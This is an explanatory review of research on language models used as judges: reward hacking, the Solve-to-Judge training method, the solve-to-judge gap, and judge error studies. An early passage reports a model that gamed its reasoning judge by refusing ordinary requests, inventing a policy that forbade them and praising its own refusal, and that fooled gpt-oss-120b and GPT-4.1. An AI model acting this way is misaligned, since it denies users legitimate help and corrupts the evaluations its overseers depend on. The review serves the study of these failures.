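All of these results come from fixed sets of responses. A model being trained on a judge's scores keeps changing its outputs and can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar benchmark scores, each used to train the same 8B model. The model trained with an ordinary Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving. The model trained with RRM-32B,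 which had special training as a reasoning judge, got much worse even as its rewards rose.

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale studied the problem more systematically in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges reasoned before scoring, while others gave the score directly. Each judge then supplied rewards for training other models on general requests, and gpt-oss-120b graded those models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

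For each judge, the table shows its agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test and the grades eventually received by the models trained with that judge. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Final grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | low |
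| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | high |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict the outcome well. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table but led to high grades, while the judge with the highest agreement did not. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the reward hacking without preventing it. Judges that averaged 982 tokens of reasoning gave better results than those that averaged 200 or 43.

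Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a small Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it got its high grades by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy that forbade them, and praising its own refusal. It did this in all 100 or so examples they checked. gpt-oss-120b rewarded these outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to catch the trick.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. It scored the Llama model at 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the popular Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but at only 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3.

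The reasoning judges did not prevent reward hacking. Models trained with them produced outputs that both the judge and the standard graded too highly. Distillation may explain this, since a judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning could learn to make the same mistakes. Models trained with judges that skipped distillation did not get high grades.

The study covers open-ended requests, where no rule can be used to detect a pointless refusal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a sequel to J1, had more success in mathematics. It used a reasoning judge, without reference answers, to reward solutions to problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. The trained model scored 43.4%, against 39.6% for a model trained with rule-based rewards on easily checked problems. A model trained with rule-based rewards on the hard-to-check problems, where those rewards were less accurate, scored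 35.7%.

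## Solve-to-Judge: rewarding the judge's own solution as well as its verdict

RM-R1's training rewards only the judge's verdict. Solve-to-Judge (S2J), which Sun and colleagues published in September 2025, bases half of the reward on the judge's own solution.

The judging prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark, which *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces, already tells the judge to write its own answer before judging the others. Sun and colleagues added a reward for getting that answer right, hoping to close the gap between what a model can solve and what it can judge.

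### Measuring the gap

The solve-to-judge gap is the share of problems a model solves correctly on its own for which it picks the wrong response from a pair. It is written P(j=0 | s=1), where s = 1 means the model solves the problem and j = 1 means it picks the right response. If a model solves 100 of 200 problems and gives a wrong verdict on 37 of those 100, its gap is 37%, regardless of its verdicts on the other 100. A judge with a gap of about 50% does no better on the problems it can solve than one that picks responses at random.

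Sun and colleagues measured the gap on three parts of the PPE Correctness benchmark: MMLU-Pro (academic questions from many fields), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested twelve open-weight models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, all derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. Four were general models and eight were specially trained as judges. The table gives averages over the three parts for eight of the twelve.

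| Judge | Problems solved | Right verdicts | Right verdicts, given the true answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 94.4% | 16.0% |
| RISE-Judge 7B | 47.1% | 60.5% | 87.4% | 34.9% |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 67.0% | 67.1% | 92.6% | 30.0% |
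| RM-R1 7B, from DeepSeek | 70.2% | 69.2% | 88.5% | 23.6% |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek | 80.8% | 81.6% | 96.5% | 13.9% |

Across all twelve models, the gap ran from 13.9% to 37.3%. Training a model as a judge shrank the gap less than starting from a larger model that reasons at length. The 32B DeepSeek model, which was not trained as a judge, had a smaller gap than any of the 7B judges.

Sun and colleagues also gave the judges the true answer. The 32B judges then averaged 92.6% to 96.5% accuracy, while the 7B judges averaged 82.6% to 91.5%. Even then, Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong response about one time in six. So some of its errors come from comparing responses badly, which a better solution of its own can't fix.

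The published figures can also be used to calculate a judge's accuracy on problems it can't solve. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B solved 66.0% of the problems and had a gap of 33.7%, meaning it gave right verdicts on 66.3% of the problems it solved. Those right verdicts made up 43.8% of all its verdicts (0.660 × 0.663). It was right on 66.8% overall, so the remaining 23.0 points must come from the 34.0% of problems it failed to solve, and it judged about 68% of those correctly. It therefore judged the problems it could solve no better than the ones it couldn't. The same calculation gives 66% on solved problems and 57% on unsolved ones for MMLU-Pro, and 56% and 49% for GPQA, so being able to solve a problem helped a little on those two benchmarks.

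GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen2.5-7B solved only 32.0%. A model that knew the answer to 9% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same. Most of the questions Qwen2.5-7B "solved" could therefore be lucky guesses. If so, it had little ability to carry over into judging, and its 44.5% gap on GPQA is not very surprising.

Sun and colleagues describe themselves as the first to identify the gap, but others had measured it earlier. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answer 905 trivia questions, then grade other models' answers to the same questions without a key. They put the judges' accuracy on questions they had answered correctly at 80% to 90%. The counts in their own results are slightly worse:

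| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,361 | 228 | 102 | 221 | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1,302 | 356 | 460 | 118 | 21.2% |
| PaLM-2 | 1,450 | 150 | 51 | 262 | 21.5% |

The three error rates are nearly equal, but the judges behaved very differently. GPT-4 rejected about 80% of the wrong answers, while PaLM-2 rejected only 16% and accepted almost every answer. These models are proprietary, a type Sun and colleagues did not test, but they date from 2023 and were asked only to output a label. The rates also can't be compared directly with the S2J figures, because grading single answers has no fixed chance level of 50%.

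### How the reward works

The S2J prompt contains the question and both responses, with instructions for the judge to solve the question, evaluate the responses with reference to its own solution, and name the better one. For a question with a fixed answer, the judge puts its final answer in a box, where a program can read it. For an open-ended request, the judge writes its own full response between two markers.

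Each output then earns up to 1 point:

- 0.5 if the verdict names the better response
- 0.5 if the judge's own solution is right

When a task has no fixed answer, a rule can't settle the second half, so a separate reward model assesses the judge's response instead.

Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 outputs for each prompt. The table shows what the second reward changes, using a hypothetical group of four outputs that covers every combination of right and wrong solutions and verdicts. It gives each output's S2J reward and the resulting advantage. The last two columns give the advantages if the reward covered only the verdict or only the solution.

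| Own solution | Verdict | S2J reward | S2J advantage | Verdict reward only | Solving reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| right | wrong | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| wrong | right | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

The average S2J reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, which gives the advantages of ±1.41. The second and third outputs earn the same reward, equal to the average, so S2J leaves both neutral. In the third, the judge's solution was wrong but its verdict was right, which a verdict-only reward would count as a full success. In the second, the judge solved the problem but picked the wrong response, which is the failure Sun and colleagues set out to remove.

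The solving reward has no effect on problems that the judge always solves. If all four solutions are right and two verdicts are wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with a verdict-only reward. The solving reward matters when the judge solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others. It then provides a training signal even if every verdict in the group is right, whereas a verdict-only reward gives none. If S2J improves verdicts on problems the judge already solves every time, the improvement must come from what the judge learned on other problems.

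The reward does not depend on whether the verdict follows from the solution. A judge could solve the problem, ignore its own answer and choose the more polished response, and it would still earn full reward whenever that response was right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises verdict-based training for a similar reason, arguing that researchers wrongly expect rewarding the right choice to produce sound analysis. S2J also checks one part of that analysis, the final answer of the judge's own solution.

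### A worked example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the gap with this problem. The point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, so one point must be on the graph of y = f(x). What is the sum of that point's coordinates?

Substituting x = 4 and y = 7 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10.

Response A reaches f(2 · 4) = 2 but then mistakenly divides the original x-coordinate by 2 instead of multiplying, which gives the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. Response B finds the point (8, 2) and answers 10.

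Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved this problem correctly when given only the question. When it judged the two responses, it did not write its own solution. It approved A's steps one by one, claimed that (8, 2) did not follow from the transformation, marked B's sum of 10 as incorrect, and chose A.

The S2J judge first derived f(8) = 2 and the answer 10. It then identified the faulty step in A, confirmed B's derivation and chose B.

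The two judgements came from different prompts, though. The untrained model's prompt asked it to compare the responses and give a short explanation, but didn't mention solving the problem. The S2J judge was both trained and told to solve the problem first, so the example can't show how much of the improvement came from training.

### Results

S2J improved Qwen2.5-7B on all four benchmarks. PPE Preference, the other half of PPE, uses votes from people who compared chatbots' answers to their own requests, so a verdict counts as right if it matches the person's preference.

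| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | After S2J |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 56.7% | 65.5% |
| PPE Preference | 60.4% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| RMB | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Average | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Solve-to-judge gap | 37.3% | 21.1% |

The gap fell most on MATH, from 33.7% to 12.1%. It fell from 33.7% to 18.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 44.5% to 32.5% on GPQA, where lucky guesses probably limit how far it can fall.

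The largest gain within RewardBench was on difficult chat comparisons, which rose from 58.3% to 74.1%, while reasoning rose from 80.0% to 87.5%. Part of what the judge learned therefore had little to do with checking answers. On RMB, accuracy rose by 7.1 points on helpfulness and did not change on harmlessness.

Sun and colleagues then removed each part of the reward, one at a time. The last row of the next table shows the result of keeping both rewards but training on only the mathematics pairs.

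| Training | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Solving reward only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict reward only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Both rewards | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |
| Both rewards, mathematics pairs only | 62.8% | 54.7% | 20.9% |

Adding the solving reward to the verdict reward cut the gap by a further 9.3 points and raised accuracy on PPE Correctness by 3.0 points. This is the best evidence for S2J because it compares two trained judges.

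With the solving reward alone, the judge ended up worse than before training and close to guessing. This is probably because a right solution gets the same reward whether the verdict after it is right or wrong (last column of the advantage table), so nothing in the training pulls the verdict toward the better response. Each update still changes the whole model, including whatever it had used to compare responses. Accuracy fell on both halves of PPE, so the model did become a worse judge, even if part of the rise in the figure came from harder problems that it had learned to solve and that then entered the calculation.

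The mathematics-only row fits poorly with the idea that the gap explains a judge's errors. That judge had a gap of 20.9%, compared with 30.4% for the verdict-only judge, but their accuracy on PPE Correctness was almost the same, at 62.8% and 62.5%. Adding the other training data then raised accuracy to 65.5% without changing the gap. PPE Correctness also contains programming and instruction-following tasks, which the gap calculation leaves out, and a judge's accuracy can rise or fall on problems it can't solve. A smaller gap is good in itself, but it doesn't guarantee a proportionally better judge.

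### How far the claims hold

Sun and colleagues correctly claim the largest reduction in the gap, 16.2 points against 6.6 for the next best 7B judge, but some other judges end up with smaller gaps. On MATH, the 7B RM-R1 judge from DeepSeek had a gap of 9.8%, below S2J's 12.1%. Its starting model had a gap of only 15.3%, so there was less to remove. Three of the 32B models also had smaller average gaps than S2J, including the DeepSeek model that had not been trained to judge. Someone choosing a judge cares about the gap that remains, and a stronger starting model can affect it more than the S2J reward does.

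On individual benchmarks, S2J sometimes scored below other judges built on the same Qwen model. RISE-Judge scored 88.2% on RewardBench, 2.2 points higher than S2J, and 96.1% on that benchmark's reasoning questions, against 87.5% for S2J. CompassJudger-2 scored 76.5% on RMB, 1.7 points higher than S2J. RISE-Judge's 34.9% gap on PPE is hard to reconcile with its high reasoning score on RewardBench, unless the RewardBench questions are much easier or too similar to its training data. The claim that S2J is the best 7B judge of its kind is based on its average over all four benchmarks.

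The headline fall from 37.3% to 21.1% combines the effects of prompting and training, because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was given the ordinary judging prompt while S2J was given the solve-first one. Even without training, GPT-4 failed less than half as often on the MT-Bench mathematics questions when its prompt told it to solve them first. Testing the untrained Qwen model with the solve-first prompt would have separated the two effects, but the ablation does not include that test.

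Sun and colleagues also describe the training as "self-evolution" that needs no stronger model for distillation. This is fair in that S2J did not train on another model's judgements, whereas RM-R1 learned from ones written by Claude and o3. But S2J still relied on outside models for its data and part of its reward. A 32B model wrote responses for its training pairs, and a separate reward model scored its answers to open-ended requests.

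Sun and colleagues include no proprietary judge in their main comparison, but results from other papers allow a rough one. On RewardBench, S2J scored 86.0%, and the RM-R1 paper reports 86.7% for GPT-4o. The RMB figures aren't comparable across the two papers, because the RM-R1 paper reports 66.4% for its own 7B Qwen judge, while Sun and colleagues measured the same judge at 72.9%.

In the TIR-Judge experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74.8% on PPE Correctness without running code. The untrained Qwen3-8B, an open model newer than S2J's Qwen2.5-7B and similar in size, scored 65.5%, matching S2J without S2J's training. S2J might well improve a newer model too, but the published results cover only Qwen2.5-7B.

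### Whether learning to judge also teaches solving

S2J trains both skills together, so it can't show how much either one helps the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained them separately. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on solving mathematics problems. They trained another copy for the same number of steps on judging whether its own solutions were correct, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Both copies then judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

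| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to judge. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but at 7B, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. The effect of solving practice remains uncertain, because only three models were tested and the results at 3B and 7B were opposite. Solving practice did not consistently cause a collapse like the one in S2J's solving-only run, perhaps because these models practised under an ordinary prompt. In the S2J run, the model wrote verdicts throughout training but was never rewarded for correct ones.

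Transfer from judging to solving looked more dependable. Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the judging-trained models scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% in order of size, and the solving-trained models scored 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The judging-trained models also wrote less. At 7B, they used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the solving-trained models.

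Models trained to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, but training to solve had not helped much. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 1.5B model's majority-vote accuracy was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The models are also very small by current standards, and Chen, Wang and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to larger ones or to subjects other than mathematics.

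A larger test came from Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, published in January. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions. Then they trained it in two stages:

1. In the judging stage, the model read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote an analysis and output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. It earned a reward of 1 if that matched the true label.
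2. In the solving stage, the same model solved problems and earned a reward of 1 for each right final answer.

The training set had 113,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For the judging stage, Duo and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem, eight from the model itself and eight from Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They favoured problems that had both, since the wrong solutions to those are often nearly right. They gave the model only the final write-up to judge, without the long chain of reasoning behind it, because they thought the reasoning would be a distraction.

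They compared JudgeRLVR, which spent 145 training steps on judging and then 105 on solving, with a model that spent all 250 on solving. The table also includes two ablations. One skipped the solving stage, and the other kept it but replaced the judging stage with an equal mixture of judging and solving. "Other subjects" averages scores on tests of science, instruction-following, programming, general knowledge and logic.

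| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Tokens per mathematics answer | Accuracy on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% |
| Mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% |
| Judging, then solving (JudgeRLVR) | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% |

JudgeRLVR beat solving-only training by 3.7 points on mathematics, and its average answer was 37% shorter. Duo and colleagues report a 42% reduction, which is the average of the percentage cuts on the five mathematics tests. During the solving stage, the model also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which usually mark a change of course mid-solution.

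The most interesting evidence that judging practice can improve solving comes from the model that practised only judging. It had not practised solving since its fine-tuning, yet it gained almost as much on mathematics as the model that practised only solving, and 4.1 points more on other subjects. Duo and colleagues stress that judging practice alone falls well short of the full method. This is true for mathematics, where the solving stage added another 3.9 points, but on other subjects it added only 0.3.

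Their case for putting judging first is weaker. The mixed version scored 79.7% on mathematics and the strict order 79.8%, a negligible difference. The strict order's advantages were shorter answers and better results in other subjects, mostly instruction-following and programming. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried the same order on their small models, with 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving. Compared with training only to solve, average accuracy rose by 1.4 points at 1.5B and 0.6 at 3B, but fell by 0.2 at 7B. Alternating between the two tasks throughout training did better at every size, with gains of 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points.

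A single test also accounts for much of JudgeRLVR's gain on mathematics. Accuracy rose 9.2 points on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, from 60.8% to 70.0%, compared with an average of 2.3 points on the other four tests. That test has only 30 problems, though the model attempted each one ten times.

*JudgeRLVR* reports how well the models solve problems but not how well they judge solutions. Its results therefore support the claim that learning to judge helps a model solve problems, but they don't show whether the later solving stage preserved or damaged the judging skill learned in the first stage.

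### Later training, and whose work the judge checks

Several later methods also train one model to solve and judge, but mostly so that it can check its own work. *FABSVer* (2026) has the model write a solution and a verdict on it in a single output, with a combined reward. The main benefit is that training needs fewer outputs. Training on 100 questions with eight solutions each and four separate verdicts per solution takes 100 × 8 × (1 + 4) = 4,000 outputs, while putting the verdict in the same output as the solution takes 800. S2J also avoids separate outputs, since its judge solves the problem and gives a verdict in one pass.

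*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also places the verdict after the solution and reports that learning to judge didn't slow the model's progress at solving. In *V₁* (2026), training a model to solve problems and compare pairs of its own solutions worked better than training it only to solve, or to solve and grade solutions one at a time. *ReSI-Math* (November 2026) keeps solving and judging separate and extends both to problems with images. Its judge earns a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether a solution reaches the right answer, much as in JudgeRLVR's first stage.

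A model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at judging its own solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) examined how well models from several families, such as Qwen and Llama, judge their own solutions and each other's. Stronger solvers were more useful for checking the work of other families but less useful for checking their own work. A strong model tends to accept solutions that resemble what it would have written, which helps it catch a weaker model's unfamiliar errors but makes it more likely to miss errors it would make too.

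Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured the difference directly. Small open-weight models answered each problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a judge examined one solution for each distinct answer, without knowing how often the model had given that answer. A fixed rule then kept the majority answer or replaced it. They ran this procedure both with a stronger model as the judge and with the solver judging its own solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with taking the majority answer.

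| Benchmark | Stronger judge | Solver judging itself |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +5.0 points | −3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | +5.9 points | −2.3 points |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | +3.5 points | −2.2 points |

The prompt, solutions and rule were identical, so only the choice of judge can explain why one column is positive and the other negative. The solvers approved their own reasoning about ten times as often as the stronger judge approved it.

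The choice of judge mattered more than the judging procedure. The more elaborate procedure, which made the judge quote the facts each solution relied on and check them one by one, gave worse results. The stronger judge did better by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points when Agrawal and colleagues let it reason freely instead.

The test gave the stronger judge an advantage relevant to the solve-to-judge gap. Half of the problems were altered versions of existing ones, and the stronger judge had helped vet them, so the set included only altered problems it had already solved. It was still useful on the original problems, which were not filtered this way, with gains of 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

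## What happens when the judge's own solution is wrong

A judge that solves the problem first can reach a wrong verdict because its own solution is wrong. If this happens often, models that solve more problems should also judge better. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reported that pattern before RM-R1 and S2J appeared.

### JudgeBench and the link between solving and judging

Each JudgeBench item is a question with one right and one wrong response, both written by GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and kept only the questions that had both right and wrong ones. Because the same model wrote both responses, their style offers few clues about which is right. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

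The judge compares every pair in both orders. It gets credit only if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that chose between the two responses at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. Tan and colleagues, however, treat 50% as the score for guessing.

With the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge solve the problem first, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 73.1%, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 80.9%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a prompt that required only a preference. The difference between GPT-4o's two scores doesn't isolate the effect of solving first, because the Arena-Hard prompt also required an analysis of both responses.

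Tan and colleagues then had four models answer the same questions directly.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
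| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The overall scores for judging and solving are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. Four models are weak evidence for that, and the overall scores combine large differences in opposite directions. Every model was better at judging mathematics solutions than at producing them, and worse at judging code than at writing it. The prompt also made the judges solve each problem before choosing, so the test itself created some link between the two scores.

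The scores themselves are out of date. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 87.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open-weight Qwen3.5 27B scored 77.4% and gpt-oss-120b scored 71.1%. The paper counts one verdict per pair, which is easier than requiring the judge to be right in both orders. It also tests Qwen3.5 without extended reasoning and includes no very large open model, so the gap of about 16 points between the best proprietary and open models probably overstates the proprietary lead.

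A second set of 270 pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is harder. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on these, as expected, since it answers these questions inconsistently. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four judges that output a decision without explanation scored between 73.7% and 78.3% on the Claude pairs, and all four scored lower than on GPT-4o's.

### False rejections on hard problems

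Zhou and colleagues asked which kinds of judging error come from failing to solve the problem. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model both solved and judged 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 academic questions and 901 logic and science questions, drawn from 12 benchmarks. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate across all 15 models as the measure of a problem's difficulty. Each judge then read eight of each solver's attempts at each problem, half of them correct where possible, without a reference answer.

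As problems got easier, the judges accepted more of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. Harder problems therefore made the judges less accurate mainly by leading them to reject more correct solutions.

The researchers attribute this to judges working out their own answer and rejecting whatever differs from it, even though the prompt only tells them to look for mistakes. In one of their examples, Bob and Alice each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns either of the two balls that now share a colour, which has a probability of 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, also counted six possible draws and two favourable ones, but then gave 1/5 as the right answer and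 rejected the solution.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's written verdicts. In one prompt, it checked whether GPT-4o had produced its own solution, even a partial or implicit one. In a second prompt, it was given the true answer and checked whether GPT-4o's reasoning, apart from the verdict, contradicted that answer or contained a false statement. They counted only cases where both were true, which made up 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems and a smaller share on easier ones.

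Zhou and colleagues call faulty solutions a large driving factor of false rejections, but the count shows only that the two occur together. A judge that rejects a correct answer has to give a reason, which will often be false, so its own wrong answer may be an excuse for the rejection rather than the cause. The ball problem may be an example, because GPT-4o had just agreed to the two numbers that give 1/3, and its stated reason for 1/5 (only one specific ball out of six would do) would actually give 1/6. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the share only for false rejections, so it can't be compared with a rate for correct acceptances. In 60.9% of the false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found no faulty solution by the judge.

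Some of the rejections may not be meaningful mistakes. In another example, the text states that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether one can infer that they are reptiles. The answer key lists "Uncertain", because nothing in the text rules out an animal being both, but the judge answered "No".

### What pure answer-matching would predict

It helps to work out what would happen if a judge did nothing except solve the problem and compare answers. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) sets out a model of such a judge. The judge finds the right answer with probability *c*, independently of the solution it is checking. When it goes wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the other answers. If there are *k* possible answers, then:

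TPR = c

TNR = 1 − (1 − c) / (k − 1)

The judge accepts a correct solution only if the judge's own answer is correct, which gives the first formula. It accepts a wrong solution only if it has made the same mistake, which gives the second.

| Problems the judge can solve | TPR | TNR, four options | Balanced accuracy, four options | Balanced accuracy, open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 95% |
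| 50% | 50% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 40% | 55% |

With four options, the judge does no better than chance if it solves only 25% of the problems, as guessing would, and worse than chance if it solves fewer. Zhou and colleagues saw this on their hardest logic questions, some of which had three options. A judge that always got the three-option questions wrong would reject every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%.

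The formulas fit the main trend in Zhou's results, that accuracy on correct solutions drops most when the judge can't solve the problem. Their predictions for wrong solutions are far off. Open-ended mathematics problems have so many possible wrong answers that two models should almost never reach the same one by chance. The formulas therefore predict that the judge will reject nearly all wrong solutions, but the real judges rejected far fewer.

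### Errors that strong solvers make

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the gap doesn't arise simply because stronger solvers fail on harder problems. Nearly every judge rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was stronger, and so did two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict.

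In one problem, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Only 2 is even, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 case in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36), which gives 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly, but then added in the odd sums as well and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B found the contradiction in this solution and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, reasoned consistently from there to 25/36, and approved every step of Llama's solution.

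In this case the judge never produced its own solution when judging the second response, although it had just shown that it could. The case is therefore an example of the solve-to-judge gap rather than of a wrong solution by the judge. A prompt to solve the problem first might have prevented the mistake. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. Stronger solvers made fewer of these visible errors, so a judge that reads their solutions without solving the problem itself has less to notice.

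### Where a better solver makes a better judge

Averaged over all the problems, models that solved more also judged better, as in JudgeBench. The relationship was close to linear only for problems of medium difficulty, which the average model solved in 40% to 50% of attempts.

On hard mathematics problems, better solvers were almost no better at judging. In one band, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Simply checking whether each solution's answer matched their own would have given them 80% and 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their judging still differed by about 10 points. That difference presumably comes from how well each model spots subtle errors in someone else's work.

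This is why GPT-4o was sometimes little better than Qwen2.5-7B at filtering answers. On very easy problems, both accepted nearly all the correct solutions, and there were few wrong ones to remove. On the hardest problems, neither judged well. When the solver was strong, both missed most of its errors. In all three cases, filtering with either judge raised the share of right answers by about 10 points at best, so the cheaper Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-4o only because neither helped much. On problems that were hard but not the hardest, GPT-4o improved the results substantially more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

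Filtering helped most when weaker models attempted problems that the judge could solve. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, introduces a measure for this use of a judge. Suppose the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. With enough attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the judge's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Verifier gain is the improvement over using the solver alone:

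Verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

The table shows three invented judges reading 100 solutions, 50 of them correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judging accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
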